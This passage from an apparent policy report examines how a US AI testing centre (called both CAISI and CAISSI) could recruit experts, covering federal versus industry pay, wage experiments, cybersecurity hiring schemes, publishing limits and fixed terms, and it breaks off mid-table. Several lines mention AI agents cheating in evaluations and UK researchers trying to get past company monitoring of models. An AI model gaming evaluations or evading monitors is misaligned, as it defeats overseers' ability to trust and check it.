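The Federal Salary Council measures the gap by comparing similar jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates what non-federal employers pay for each occupation at each level of difficulty, and Office of Personnel Management staff compare these estimates with General Schedule pay for the same level of work. The Council's *Level of Comparability Payments for January 2026* (2025) reports that non-federal salaries were 56.57% above basic federal rates in March 2024. Local supplements had already raised federal pay by an average of 25.54%, so the remaining gap was 24.72% (1.5657 ÷ 1.2554 − 1).

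That figure isn't directly comparable with CBO's 10%, because the Council measures how far other employers' pay is above federal pay, while CBO measures how far federal pay is below private pay. If other employers pay 24.72% more, federal employees earn about 20% less, which is the figure comparable with CBO's 10%.

Most of the remaining disagreement probably arises because the Council compares similar jobs, while CBO compares people with similar experience. CBO cites evidence that federal employees reach senior positions sooner than people in the private sector. If a federal engineer with eight years' experience holds a job that a company would usually give to someone with twelve, the Council compares her pay with the pay of a private-sector engineer with twelve years' experience, and CBO compares it with the pay of one with eight. Differences in coverage don't explain the Council's larger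 gap. The Council includes small employers, which tend to pay less, and this should make its gap smaller. CBO's gap would shrink from 10% to 4% if it ignored employer size.

CBO's method is closer to the choice a candidate faces, since candidates compare the offers they could get themselves. The Council's method is closer to what an agency would have to pay to compete equally with other employers for a particular job. Neither method can fully account for ability or motivation, which probably matter a great deal in AI research.

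The Council's estimate is also weak for AI because it gives one percentage for all occupations in an area. The Labor Secretary and the heads of OPM and the White House budget office, who together form the President's Pay Agent, note in their *pay agent report for 2025* an old concern that this may leave some vital occupations badly underpaid and others overpaid. They still believe there is a substantial gap overall. The law aims to reduce the gap in each area to 5%, but presidents and Congress have held pay rises down, and the government has missed that target every year since the system began in 1994, according to *Federal Workforce*, by Congress's audit office, GAO.

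### Pay at AI companies

The gap is much wider at the companies whose models CAISI tests. The America First Policy Institute's median pay figure of more than $500,000 comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, usually as a total of salary, bonus and shares. The institute presents it as an industry figure but cites the site's page on Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and other AI companies may pay less. The institute also compares this total with a federal salary ceiling of $195,200, which excludes bonuses and benefits. The gap would still be large after any plausible correction for these problems.

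The institute also cites more extreme examples, including reports that Meta offered up to $1.5 billion to recruit for its superintelligence team and that over 80% of staff at the chip designer Nvidia have become millionaires. The Meta offer has no bearing on ordinary recruitment. Nvidia's case is more relevant because it suggests that rising share prices can enrich much of a company's workforce, not only its executives.

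Better evidence on the highest earners comes from economists who linked academic publications to US Census data on employers and employees. This let them track where 42,000 AI researchers worked and what they earned over two decades. They found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. That is five times the difference in 2001, which would have been about $300,000. As the difference grew, researchers increasingly moved to large, established firms.

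This study compares industry with universities, not with government. Government researchers and professors may earn different amounts, but even senior federal scientific posts pay at most $228,000, so the gap between industry and government is probably of the same order for these scientists. They are a tiny group, since the top 1% would be only 420 people even if all 42,000 researchers had worked in industry. The study also identifies researchers by their publications, but researchers publish less after moving to industry, and the study may miss engineers who build AI systems but don't write papers.

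Pay for AI work can also rise much faster than federal pay. The *AI Talent Report*, by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, cites a survey in which AI professionals' salaries grew by 10% to 13% between 2021 and 2022. It also estimates that labour accounts for 29% to 49% of total costs at companies training the most advanced models.

### What two years in government would cost

The table gives three illustrative cases of someone who spends two years in government instead of at an AI company. The company and government pay figures in the first three rows are assumptions, and the other rows are calculated from them.

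| | New graduate engineer | Mid-career research engineer | Senior frontier researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company salary and cash bonus, per year | $180,000 | $260,000 | $500,000 |
| Company shares vesting, per year | $60,000 | $240,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Government salary, per year | $100,000 | $170,000 | $228,000 |
| Salary forgone over two years | $160,000 | $180,000 | $544,000 |
| Equity forgone | $120,000 | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |
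| Total loss | $280,000 | $780,000 | $3,544,000 |
| Government pay needed to avoid a loss, per year | $240,000 | $560,000 | $2,000,000 |

The calculation assumes that salaries and share prices stay the same for two years, that the government pays no bonus and that the company replaces none of the equity. It leaves out tax, interest, any effect on later earnings, and benefits, which CBO found to be worth about the same in both sectors for people with doctorates. The two experienced staff leave eighteen months into a four-year grant, so they forfeit shares that would have vested over the next thirty months. The loss doesn't include shares that have already vested, although conflict-of-interest rules may force their owners to sell them.

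The new graduate has no unvested equity to lose, but the offer she turns down includes a $240,000 grant, half of which would have vested during her two years in government. Her $100,000 government salary is slightly above the starting rate for grade 12 in Dallas, $97,307, and is meant to represent a junior job such as one on CAISI's Partnerships team, for which NIST accepted a PhD in place of experience. If she had enough experience for the lower band of the Agent Security post, she would earn at least $121,785 and forgo about $116,000 in salary instead of $160,000.

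The mid-career engineer is in the position described earlier, with 3,000 unvested shares that have risen from $50 to $200 each. Her salary and the shares that vest each year total $500,000, close to the median that the America First Policy Institute quotes. In salary alone, she gives up little more than the new graduate. Equity accounts for more than three-quarters of her loss, and most of that equity's value comes from the rise in the share price. At the original $50, her unvested shares would be worth $150,000, and her total loss would be $330,000.

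About $480,000 of the $600,000 would have vested while she was in government, and the other $120,000 in the six months after that. If she returned to the company, a new grant might make up for the $120,000, though a grant at the current price would not restore the gain on her old shares.

The senior researcher's $1.7 million a year is about what an industry scientist would earn if a comparable academic earned $200,000 and the full $1.5 million difference between industry and academic pay applied. The assumed split between salary and shares affects when he would lose the money more than how much. Someone with a larger or more recent share grant could forfeit several times as much.

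Existing rules can come closest to closing the gap for the new graduate. If she qualified for the lower band and OPM approved a 50% bonus, she would receive about $182,700 a year, slightly more than the company's salary. She would still forgo the shares, though their value could fall as well as rise. The gap may also be modest for candidates who don't work at leading AI companies, such as university researchers, software engineers at ordinary firms, and some of the biologists and chemists CAISSI needs. A mid-career engineer who has already left her company has no unvested shares to lose, so on the table's assumptions a government job would cost her $180,000 in salary over two years, plus any equity a new employer would have offered.

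The existing exceptions make only a small difference for an engineer who still has valuable unvested shares. The engineer in the table would still lose about $614,000 if she were paid $253,100, the normal limit on total pay. She would need $560,000 a year, more than twice that limit, to avoid any loss. The senior researcher would need $2 million a year, about ten times the top salary that CAISI advertised and five times the US President's salary.

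## Would higher government pay bring in more experts?

A government can recruit more experts without matching industry pay, because some candidates will accept less money for work they prefer. The usefulness of a pay rise depends on how many more candidates would accept jobs and whether they are the people an oversight body needs. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on this with AI specialists, so the evidence comes from other public employees.

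### A wage experiment in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Their job was to find gaps in public services and work with local authorities to fill them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment drive as an experiment. The government advertised the job through colleges in 106 places. In 65 of them, chosen at random, the advertisements offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time), and in the other 41 they offered 3,750. The job was the same everywhere, so any consistent differences between the two groups of applicants should be due to the wage.

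The higher wage attracted stronger candidates, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam. Applicants in places offering the higher wage scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs.

Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that higher public pay attracts people who care more about money than about public service. Applicants from the high-wage places scored slightly higher on an index of public-service motivation, by 0.09 standard deviations. However, applicants for a government job have a reason to sound public-spirited, and perhaps a stronger one when the job pays better.

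The government then made offers to a random selection of the eligible applicants. At the lower wage 42.9% accepted, and at the higher wage about 58% did, even though the second group had better-paid alternatives. The higher wage also made up for drawbacks of the job, such as distance from home. At the lower wage, every additional ten kilometres reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points, but at the higher wage distance made almost no difference.

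Dal Bó and colleagues estimate an elasticity of labour supply of about 2, so 1% more pay brings in about 2% more people willing to do the job. At that rate, a 30% rise would increase their number by about 69% (1.3² = 1.69). If AI PhDs responded in the same way, a 30% rise would have brought about fifteen of them into government in 2024 instead of nine.

AI PhDs at leading companies would probably respond much less to higher pay than the Mexican applicants did. Those applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last job. The lower offer was 12% below that average and the higher offer 17% above it, so for a typical applicant the increase turned a pay cut into a pay rise. An engineer who makes $500,000 at an AI company would still take a very large cut if the government raised its offer from $170,000 to $221,000. The experiment is a better guide to people whose other options pay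 about as much as government does, such as many university scientists. Even for them, it doesn't show whether the stronger applicants do better work, because Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure performance on the job.

### Financial regulators

Decades ago, the US Congress let the main financial regulators leave the General Schedule and set their own pay, and it required some of them to keep their pay and benefits comparable with one another's. According to GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007), Congress did this because the agencies had trouble recruiting and keeping staff and because it did not want them competing for the same people. The comparability rule for the banking agencies dates from a 1989 law.

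The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, got similar freedom much later. A January 2002 law let it raise some salaries to match those of federal bank examiners, who earned more than ordinary civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*. The SEC had been losing many staff, and in testimony that April it said this was "principally" because they earned much less than people in private firms and less even than people at other financial regulators. It added that the new law would not raise its pay to private-sector levels, and should not.

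The SEC, which had already tried special pay rates and retention bonuses, received permission to pay more before it received the money to do so. In March 2002, GAO's *SEC Operations* warned that staff shortages had left the agency mostly reacting to problems, and that it could expect little relief until Congress funded the higher salaries. The new pay structure raised SEC pay by 14.18% on average, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission Washington, D.C. and National Treasury Employees Union*, a document from the FLRA, which handles disputes between federal agencies and unions. Consultants had named uncompetitive pay as a major reason staff were leaving, and the SEC expected the new structure to reduce departures.

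Staff who stayed were happier afterwards. When GAO surveyed the SEC's attorneys, accountants and examiners in 2001, they were overwhelmingly dissatisfied with their pay. When GAO surveyed employees again in spring 2004 for its *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), they were more satisfied with both their pay and their jobs, according to Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004).

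This is encouraging but weak evidence that the raise improved recruitment or reduced turnover. The survey measured satisfaction and could not include people who had already left. The SEC had also introduced work-life programmes between the two surveys, and in February 2003 it received the largest budget increase in its history, after a series of corporate scandals. A weaker job market in finance after the dot-com crash could also explain any drop in departures.

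The SEC's problem also differed from CAISSI's because some of the SEC's main competitors for staff were other regulators. A 14% pay rise can close much of the gap with a bank examiner's salary, but it would barely reduce the gap between CAISSI and a leading AI company. If CAISSI alone could pay more, some of its recruits would probably come from other federal agencies. Those hires would help the centre but wouldn't add to the number of experts in government.

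### Higher pay for cybersecurity staff

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to attract people with skills closer to those of AI evaluators. In November 2021 it launched the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS), a separate hiring and pay system that Congress had authorised years earlier. FedScoop reported that salaries could reach $255,800, the same as the vice president's, and $332,100 in special cases. The higher figure was one and a half times level I of the Executive Schedule, which would be about $380,000 in 2026, almost twice the General Schedule ceiling.

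Hiring was very slow. DHS hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September 2022, but with about a month left it had hired only about four people (Nextgov/FCW, *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow*, 2022). The total had reached 80 by April 2023 (Nextgov/FCW, *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires*, 2023) and 189 by May 2024. The department's inspector general later counted only several hundred hires, against an original estimate of 2,000 (FEDagent, *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*).

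DHS had many applicants but made few offers. Its chief information officer told Congress that the department had received nearly 25,000 applications through CTMS and made just over 345 initial offers (Hysen, 2024, *Finding 500,000*). It had a pool of more than 1,000 people who had already been assessed, and nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies across the department. Even higher salaries might have improved the pool, but DHS was already failing to hire most of the people in it.

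Hysen admitted that the department took too long to launch the system and said that building a new personnel system inside the federal government was extremely difficult. Applicants also faced skills tests and interviews, which officials described to Federal News Network as a "rigorous process." Security clearances then delayed many of those who passed. One cybersecurity specialist waited 13 months between her offer letter and her first day, according to CBS News' *Cybersecurity agency's top recruits decimated by DOGE cuts*.

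She worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian networks. CISA is not connected with CAISI, despite the similar name. Clearances still hold up recruitment at CISA, which had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for one in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

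Managers also kept using the ordinary hiring system. Jen Easterly, CISA's director until early 2025, wrote that the agency hired more than 2,000 people during her three and a half years there. Shortly after she left, only 142 of its employees were in CTMS. Most new staff therefore joined on standard federal terms, though many also received a bonus and not all were technical specialists.

CTMS is a poor test of what high salaries can do. In 2024 more than half of its employees were in entry-level or developmental roles, far from the top of the pay range. Hysen also conceded that a federal job might not make up the difference from private-sector pay. Nobody knows how many of the 25,000 applicants would have applied for the same jobs at normal federal salaries.

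Hysen also reported that CTMS had a two-year retention rate of 94%, compared with a technology industry average of 80%. But DHS had hired only about four people through it by August 2022, so hardly anyone could have completed two years when he testified in June 2024. The 94% must mostly describe people who had joined more recently, so it is weak evidence on whether higher pay keeps staff longer.

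CISA also used bonuses to keep staff. From 2015, it and its predecessor paid selected cybersecurity employees an extra 10% to 25% of salary if they were likely to leave for private firms. The scheme grew to cover nearly half of CISA's workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). The inspector general found that some recipients lacked critical cybersecurity skills, and CISA decided to end the bonuses by 30 September 2026 and rely on CTMS instead. Cybersecurity Dive found that existing employees could not transfer directly to CTMS and would have to compete for a place like outside applicants.

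### Is pay the main obstacle?

Many people in Washington believe higher pay would bring in more experts. At the hearing where Hysen testified, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, said in his opening statement that federal cybersecurity pay was "just not high enough to compete" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Finding 500,000*, 2025). The pay gap is much wider for AI specialists than for most cybersecurity staff, and researchers have moved to large firms as the gap between industry and academic pay has grown. The Mexican experiment is further evidence that pay influences people even when the job is public service in a difficult place.

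AI PhDs surveyed by CSET put salary in the second tier of their priorities, but surveys may understate the importance of money. Even on an anonymous form, people may prefer to say they choose jobs for interesting work because it sounds more respectable than a large salary. They may also not know how they would react to an offer they have never had.

There is also good evidence that pay is not the main obstacle. Universities, like government, pay less than companies, yet AI PhDs in the same survey preferred them to every other employer. DHS received over 6,000 applications when it set out to hire 50 people for its AI Corps, a team that helps the department use AI. It recruited for these jobs through direct-hire authority in the ordinary federal system, without CTMS's higher salaries. CBS News reported that some recruits to CISA had left private jobs that paid more than $1 million a year.

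These examples are limited evidence. The AI Corps was also looking for designers and product managers, so some of the 120 applications per post may have come from people who could not have tested an advanced model. The former millionaires at CISA show that some people will take an enormous pay cut, but not how many. They may have been able to afford it because they had already earned so much.

Other speakers at the hearing put more weight on how agencies recruit. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that background checks and clearances take so long that candidates are sometimes no longer available. Hysen said that private firms often give applicants a recruiter to talk to, while government applicants get automated emails. Green later asked three other witnesses in writing whether salary was the main reason Americans chose private cybersecurity jobs over federal ones.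 None had replied when the committee published the record.

Pay and delay affect different steps in hiring, so improving one increases the gain from improving the other. Suppose an agency makes 100 offers, 43 people accept and half of those give up while they wait for a clearance. About 21 start work. If the agency raised pay by a third and acceptance increased as it did in Mexico, 58 would accept and 29 would start. If it left pay alone but shortened the wait so that only a quarter gave up, 32 would start. Doing both would bring in about 44, twice the original number. The withdrawal rates are invented, but the 13-month wait at CISA suggests that an agency could lose as many recruits to delay as to low pay. An agency with money for only 20 posts would gain no extra staff from either change, though it may get a better choice of candidates.

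### Who would respond to a 30% rise?

The table applies a 30% pay rise to the illustrative candidates from the previous section and compares what each would lose by spending two years in government. For the engineer who has already left her company, it counts only salary. The last row uses the Congressional Budget Office's average hourly wages for people with a doctorate or professional degree, so it leaves out shares and benefits.

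| Candidate | Loss at current pay | Loss after a 30% rise | Share of loss removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior frontier researcher | $3,544,000 | $3,407,000 | 4% |
| Mid-career engineer with unvested shares | $780,000 | $678,000 | 13% |
| New graduate engineer | $280,000 | $220,000 | 21% |
| Mid-career engineer who has already left her company | $180,000 | $78,000 | 57% |
| Average professional with a doctorate or professional degree | $104,000 | $27,000 | 74% |

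A 30% rise would give the senior researcher an extra $68,000 a year, which is unlikely to decide whether he joins. If he does, it will be for other reasons. The engineer with unvested shares would gain $102,000 over two years but still lose more than six times as much. Even at $380,000 a year, roughly the most that CTMS's formula would now allow, she would be about $360,000 worse off over that period.

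The same $102,000 could easily persuade an engineer who is between jobs, because it covers more than half of her loss. It should matter even more to the biologists, chemists and security specialists an oversight body needs, if their other offers come from universities or ordinary firms. A 30% rise could bring a government salary close to what these candidates could earn elsewhere, as the higher wage did in Mexico, though the last row is only a rough guide to what scientists would give up.

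It is harder to predict how new graduates would respond to higher government pay. A raise would leave most of their financial loss in place, but much of that loss is in company shares of uncertain value. A graduate choosing between government and a postdoc or a less generous company would face a much smaller pay gap than the one in the table.

A pay rise could also keep people who already work for the government. They have no company shares to forfeit, and they already have their clearances. The SEC's experience suggests they notice even a 14% rise, but it does not show how many would otherwise have left.

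With OPM's approval, an agency could already pay the mid-career engineer 30% more as a bonus. The same bonus would take the senior researcher slightly over the legal limit on total pay.

Paying everyone 30% more would be an expensive way to recruit, because people who already work there would get the rise too. Take-up can be illustrated with a hypothetical testing centre that has 100 engineers on $170,000 and plenty of vacancies. If the supply of engineers responded as strongly as the supply of applicants did in Mexico, a 30% rise would let the centre employ 169 people, and its salary bill would go from $17 million to about $37.3 million. Each of the 69 additional engineers would be paid $221,000 a year but would effectively cost the centre $295,000. If supply responded half as strongly, each additional engineer would cost about $391,000.

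Limiting the rise to posts that are hard to fill would cost less, but a targeted payment can easily spread to half the workforce, as CISA's bonuses did. A centre with a fixed budget would probably gain more by offering higher pay to specialists who might otherwise work at universities, ordinary firms or other agencies than by bidding for engineers who are still waiting for large share grants to vest.

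## Do research freedom and career growth count for more than pay?

Research freedom and career prospects affect which scientists take a job, but probably few people value them enough to choose a federal salary over an offer from a leading AI company. They matter more to candidates whose other offers pay only somewhat more than government, such as many university researchers. No study appears to have measured this among staff at AI oversight bodies. The best evidence comes from studies of biologists, PhD students in science and engineering, and rural health workers.

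### What scientists will give up to publish

In a 2004 paper, the economist Scott Stern used job offers to postdoctoral biologists to test whether scientists accept lower pay in return for scientific freedom. He found that firms that restrict publishing offer higher wages, according to Sauermann and Roach's summary in *The Price of Silence*.

Stern's method matters because the best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way. Suppose a very able biologist has two offers of $130,000 from firms that let her publish and one of $150,000 from a firm that doesn't. A less able colleague has one offer of $80,000 with publishing and two of $90,000 without. Each of them would earn less by choosing a job that allows publishing, but the average offer is higher with publishing (about $113,000) than without it ($110,000). Stern therefore compared offers made to the same biologist, and his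 result depends on doing so. The result held when he left out offers from universities.

Because Stern's offers were real, they are better evidence than questionnaire answers. However, a firm that lets its scientists publish may also differ in other ways that they like, and biologists in the 1990s were choosing between salaries much closer together than those in AI today. If an engineer would give up a quarter of her pay to be able to publish, a job paying the federal ceiling of $197,200 that let her publish would be worth as much to her as one paying about $263,000 that did not. She would have to be willing to give up 61% for the job to match a $500,000 package.

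Sauermann and Roach tested Stern's idea by giving 1,400 young life scientists descriptions of research jobs in industry that were identical except for whether they allowed publishing, and asking for the lowest salary they would accept in each. The difference between the two salaries shows how much pay a scientist would give up to be able to publish. For example, someone who would accept $90,000 with publishing and $100,000 without it would give up $10,000.

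In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) report that the extra pay people would want in return for giving up publishing varied enormously among more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would refuse at almost any price. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give up publishing for no extra pay, and in the earlier study some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The discount Stern found may therefore come from a minority who care a great deal about publishing and seek out employers that allow it.

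Candidates who considered themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money in exchange for giving up publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that abler life scientists expected higher pay whether or not they could publish. For example, a strong candidate might want $120,000 with publishing and $135,000 without, while an average one would accept $90,000 for either job. An agency would then have to pay the strong candidate $30,000 more than the average one if it allowed publishing, and $45,000 more if it didn't. Forbidding publishing could therefore raise the strong candidate's salary above what the agency can legally pay.

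Scientists also have different reasons for wanting to publish, such as advancing science, winning recognition from other researchers or getting a better job later. Sauermann and Roach warn that those who publish to get a better job may accept lower pay now but later demand more or leave. This is less of a problem for an agency that hires people for only a few years, provided that they leave with work they can show to future employers.

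These prices are stated preferences, and respondents did not have to live on the salaries they named. There is some evidence that such answers predict behaviour. In the preliminary paper *Academia or Industry?*, Roach and Sauermann (2024) followed more than 3,000 STEM PhDs from graduate school into full-time work. The careers they said they wanted as students predicted who went into industry and who became tenure-track faculty, but their ability did not. The paper compares universities with industry, so it can't show whether people who say they would work for the government actually do.

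An offer of research freedom may attract people from universities more easily than people from companies. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about academic science, and more about salary, access to resources and applied work, than those who preferred universities. Testing AI models is mostly applied work, so it may suit people who prefer industry, but an agency would struggle to offer them the salary and perhaps the resources they want.

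### Advertising a career instead of a cause

Career prospects can attract abler people to public service without making them less committed to it, at least if the employer picks the best applicants. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in Zambia in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020). In 2010 the Zambian government created a new civil-service job for rural health workers and set out to hire two for each of 167 communities. Recruitment posters presented the job as the first step towards becoming a nurse or doctor in some districts, and as a way to serve the community in others. The requirements were the same everywhere.

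All the recruits received the same information about promotion when they joined, and they trained together for a year. By the end, the two groups had similar views of their prospects. If one group then did better work, it was probably because the posters had attracted different people, not because that group was trying harder to win promotion.

Recruits from the districts with career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the communities they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight was a quarter lower. This experiment measured performance on the job, which the Mexican wage experiment did not, so it is better evidence that how a government advertises a job can affect how well people do it.

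The career posters attracted applicants who were, on average, less concerned with helping others. But the most talented applicants in both groups were equally public-spirited. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that very able people could earn more elsewhere, so they are unlikely to apply unless they care about the work. The selection panels mostly hired the most talented applicants, so the government got more capable staff who were just as committed. If the panels had chosen at random, they might have had to give up some commitment to get more talent. Because NIST's direct-hire procedure doesn't rank applicants, the hiring official has to be able to recognise the best ones.

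The experiment doesn't show that career growth matters more than pay, because a career in Zambia's health service was also a route to better pay. Health workers started at $290 a month and entry-level nurses at $530. Jobs that could lead to a government career were also rare in those villages, whereas an AI engineer can find good career prospects at many companies. By 2019, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for higher-level professional training, and three had won a place and study leave. The prospect of promotion still changed who applied for the job, but AI engineers are a small community and would soon hear if an agency didn't keep its promises.

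### What government work can offer an AI researcher

Government testers can work with unreleased models from several competing companies, which an engineer at one of those companies would rarely be able to do. CAISI has agreements with five major American developers that also allow testing in classified settings. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with some or all safeguards removed, so that evaluators can measure what the models can do, including tasks they would normally refuse. According to NIST, national security specialists from more than ten agencies regularly comment on CAISI's evaluations through a task force it runs. A biologist or security engineer could learn from these specialists about real threats that an AI company might never hear of.

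AI companies also let outside research groups test their models, as Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, pointed out in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). People who want to examine models from several companies can therefore join one of those groups and avoid the federal pay scale, though usually without access to classified information.

The most unusual work in the job is also the hardest to publish. A tester can't freely write about a company's unreleased model or about classified intelligence. Sauermann and Roach found in 2014 that PhD candidates who wanted their publications to contribute to society valued being able to publish more, so these limits may deter the people whom public service attracts. A researcher who joins to warn the public about dangerous capabilities may find secrecy harder to accept than a low salary.

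### How much can CAISSI's staff publish?

CAISSI's staff can publish some of their work, but since June 2026 it has been less clear what they will be allowed to publish. That month the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Testing inside the government was expected to continue, according to the same report, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

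The order gave part of the work to agencies that operate in secret. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The NSA now has a key role in the voluntary testing programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible.

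The centre published research during 2026, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. It published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the model's release in mid-June. In July it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on another Chinese model, covered in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. NIST's list of the centre's publications has no model assessment after that one, but it includes later guidance on how companies should prepare for incidents while training and testing models.

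All the model assessments on that list from the centre's time as CAISI are of Chinese models. The most recent item about testing a model before release dates from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The centre was already publishing little about individual American models, so the pause seems to have changed its public output less than the headlines implied. The pause may still have stopped reports that the centre would otherwise have released.

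An applicant's chance to publish probably depends heavily on which team they join. NIST mentions peer-reviewed papers only in its description of Applied Systems, which studies models in ordinary use. Frontier Assessment writes reports, briefings and memos for officials. Staff can also publish methods without revealing what a particular company's model can do. For example, NIST says the centre's research blog has a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

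Partners can also publish government experts' work. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from that partnership. This makes the method public, though a government chemist who contributed might get less of the credit.

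Government testing doesn't have to be this secretive. In July 2026 Britain's institute, UK AISI, published findings on cheating by frontier models and on its attempts to get past the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. The US administration, by contrast, refused to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. When even the rules are hard to find out, someone deciding whether to join CAISSI can't easily judge how much of her work will stay secret.

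### Computing power, colleagues and promotion

An oversight body needs far less computing power than a company that trains frontier models, because it mostly runs models that others have built, but its computing costs can still be high. If a team tests a model on 500 tasks, with three scaffolds and ten attempts per task with each scaffold, it needs 15,000 runs. At an assumed $10 a run, that evaluation would cost $150,000, nearly an engineer's annual salary. Research on backdoors or on new ways to make models safer may also require training models, which costs more.

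AI PhDs in the CSET survey expected worse access to computing power in government than at universities or large companies. NIST's careers page lists each team's activities but not the computing power available, so applicants who want to do research would have to ask about it.

Losing experienced colleagues may be a bigger concern. NIST describes the centre as a startup within government, with small teams. Newcomers to a startup often learn by working closely with a few experienced people, and CAISSI has lacked stable leadership. ABC News reported that it had no permanent leader in November 2026, a month after news of the plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Small teams can give a young engineer responsibility early, but if the only person who knows how to test biological models leaves, there may be nobody left to teach her.

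A technical career ladder lets people earn promotion through technical work, without managing others. NIST has the beginnings of one, since research leadership can qualify a scientist for its higher pay band. However, the pay ceiling keeps the maximum salaries in the two bands so close that promotion brings more status than money. With a four-year limit on appointments, few people would have time for more than one promotion.

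Research associates can do science at the centre without joining the permanent staff. The Applied Systems team takes part in a National Academies programme that places researchers in federal laboratories for a limited time, with application rounds in February and August. In September 2026, it was the only one of the six teams for which NIST listed this option, and none of the six was hiring employees. Universities also employ people to work on NIST projects, but not all of these jobs involve AI research. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertises a post supporting NIST's AI programmes for someone with a bachelor's degree in social science or a related subject. The duties include sorting through public comments and helping to finish publications.

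### Early-career staff and fixed terms

In August 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies to put technology at the centre of their recruitment and set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). Hiring early-career workers has a financial advantage for an oversight body, because new graduates give up less pay by joining than experienced engineers do.

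A body that tests frontier models can't rely on new graduates alone. The technical posts that CAISI advertised in early 2026 required specialised experience that many of them would lack. If the centre hired twelve people and met the 33% goal itself, four would be early in their careers, and the other eight would have to do most of the difficult testing while teaching them. That could work well with strong senior staff, but without them the new graduates would get the slow career growth that AI PhDs already expect from government.

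Fixed terms make it easier to join government but harder to build a career there. Placements through Tech Force, OPM's programme for putting technologists in federal agencies, usually last two years. An engineer can treat that as a break from industry and is less likely to fall behind in her field than if she stayed for ten years. But two years is a short time to learn a job and then do it well.

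A centre with 40 technical posts and two-year terms would have to replace 20 people a year. If each newcomer needed six months to become fully useful, an average of ten of the 40 would still be learning at any time. Four-year terms would halve both numbers. If new staff had to wait many months for a security clearance after starting work, short terms would be even less productive.

Short terms also make the right to publish more important. An expert who will be looking for work in two years needs papers, software or a benchmark with her name on it to show the next employer, while someone who plans to spend her career at an agency can build a reputation inside it. A two-year job in which everything stays secret offers neither promotion nor a public record, so an agency will struggle to present the job as a career advance.

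### What managers can change without a new law

The manager of a testing team can change who trains a new engineer, how much time she has for her own research, and whether her name goes on what the team publishes. He can also ask for job advertisements that explain what she would learn and whom she would work with. To find out whether such advertising helps, he could randomly split a mailing list in half, send one half a recruiting email about career growth and the other half one about public service, then compare the quality of the applicants.

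Other changes need approval from NIST's leadership but not from Congress. They could include research associateships for the other five teams, more senior scientific posts, longer terms within the four-year limit and guaranteed computing time. All except the longer terms would probably cost money that the centre might otherwise spend on salaries.

Publishing is partly beyond NIST's control, because the centre would have to respect its agreements with companies and only authorised officials can declassify information. But the June pause and the classified testing process came from the executive branch, so the White House could loosen both without new legislation. Until it does, a manager can honestly promise a recruit time to develop publishable methods, but not the freedom to publish what she finds with them.

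## How far do citizenship rules, clearances and ethics rules shrink the pool?

Citizenship rules exclude about a third of the AI PhDs who would consider a US government job. Slow security clearances probably drive away some of the others, but nobody has published a count. Conflict-of-interest rules affect fewer people, but they are hardest on the staff of AI companies, who often have the most relevant experience.

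Citizenship rules, security clearances, ethics rules and background investigations are legally separate, and a candidate may face only some of them. People often call the whole process "getting cleared". The table shows how each requirement applies to a job at CAISI.

| Hurdle | Main legal basis | Who faces it at CAISSI | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
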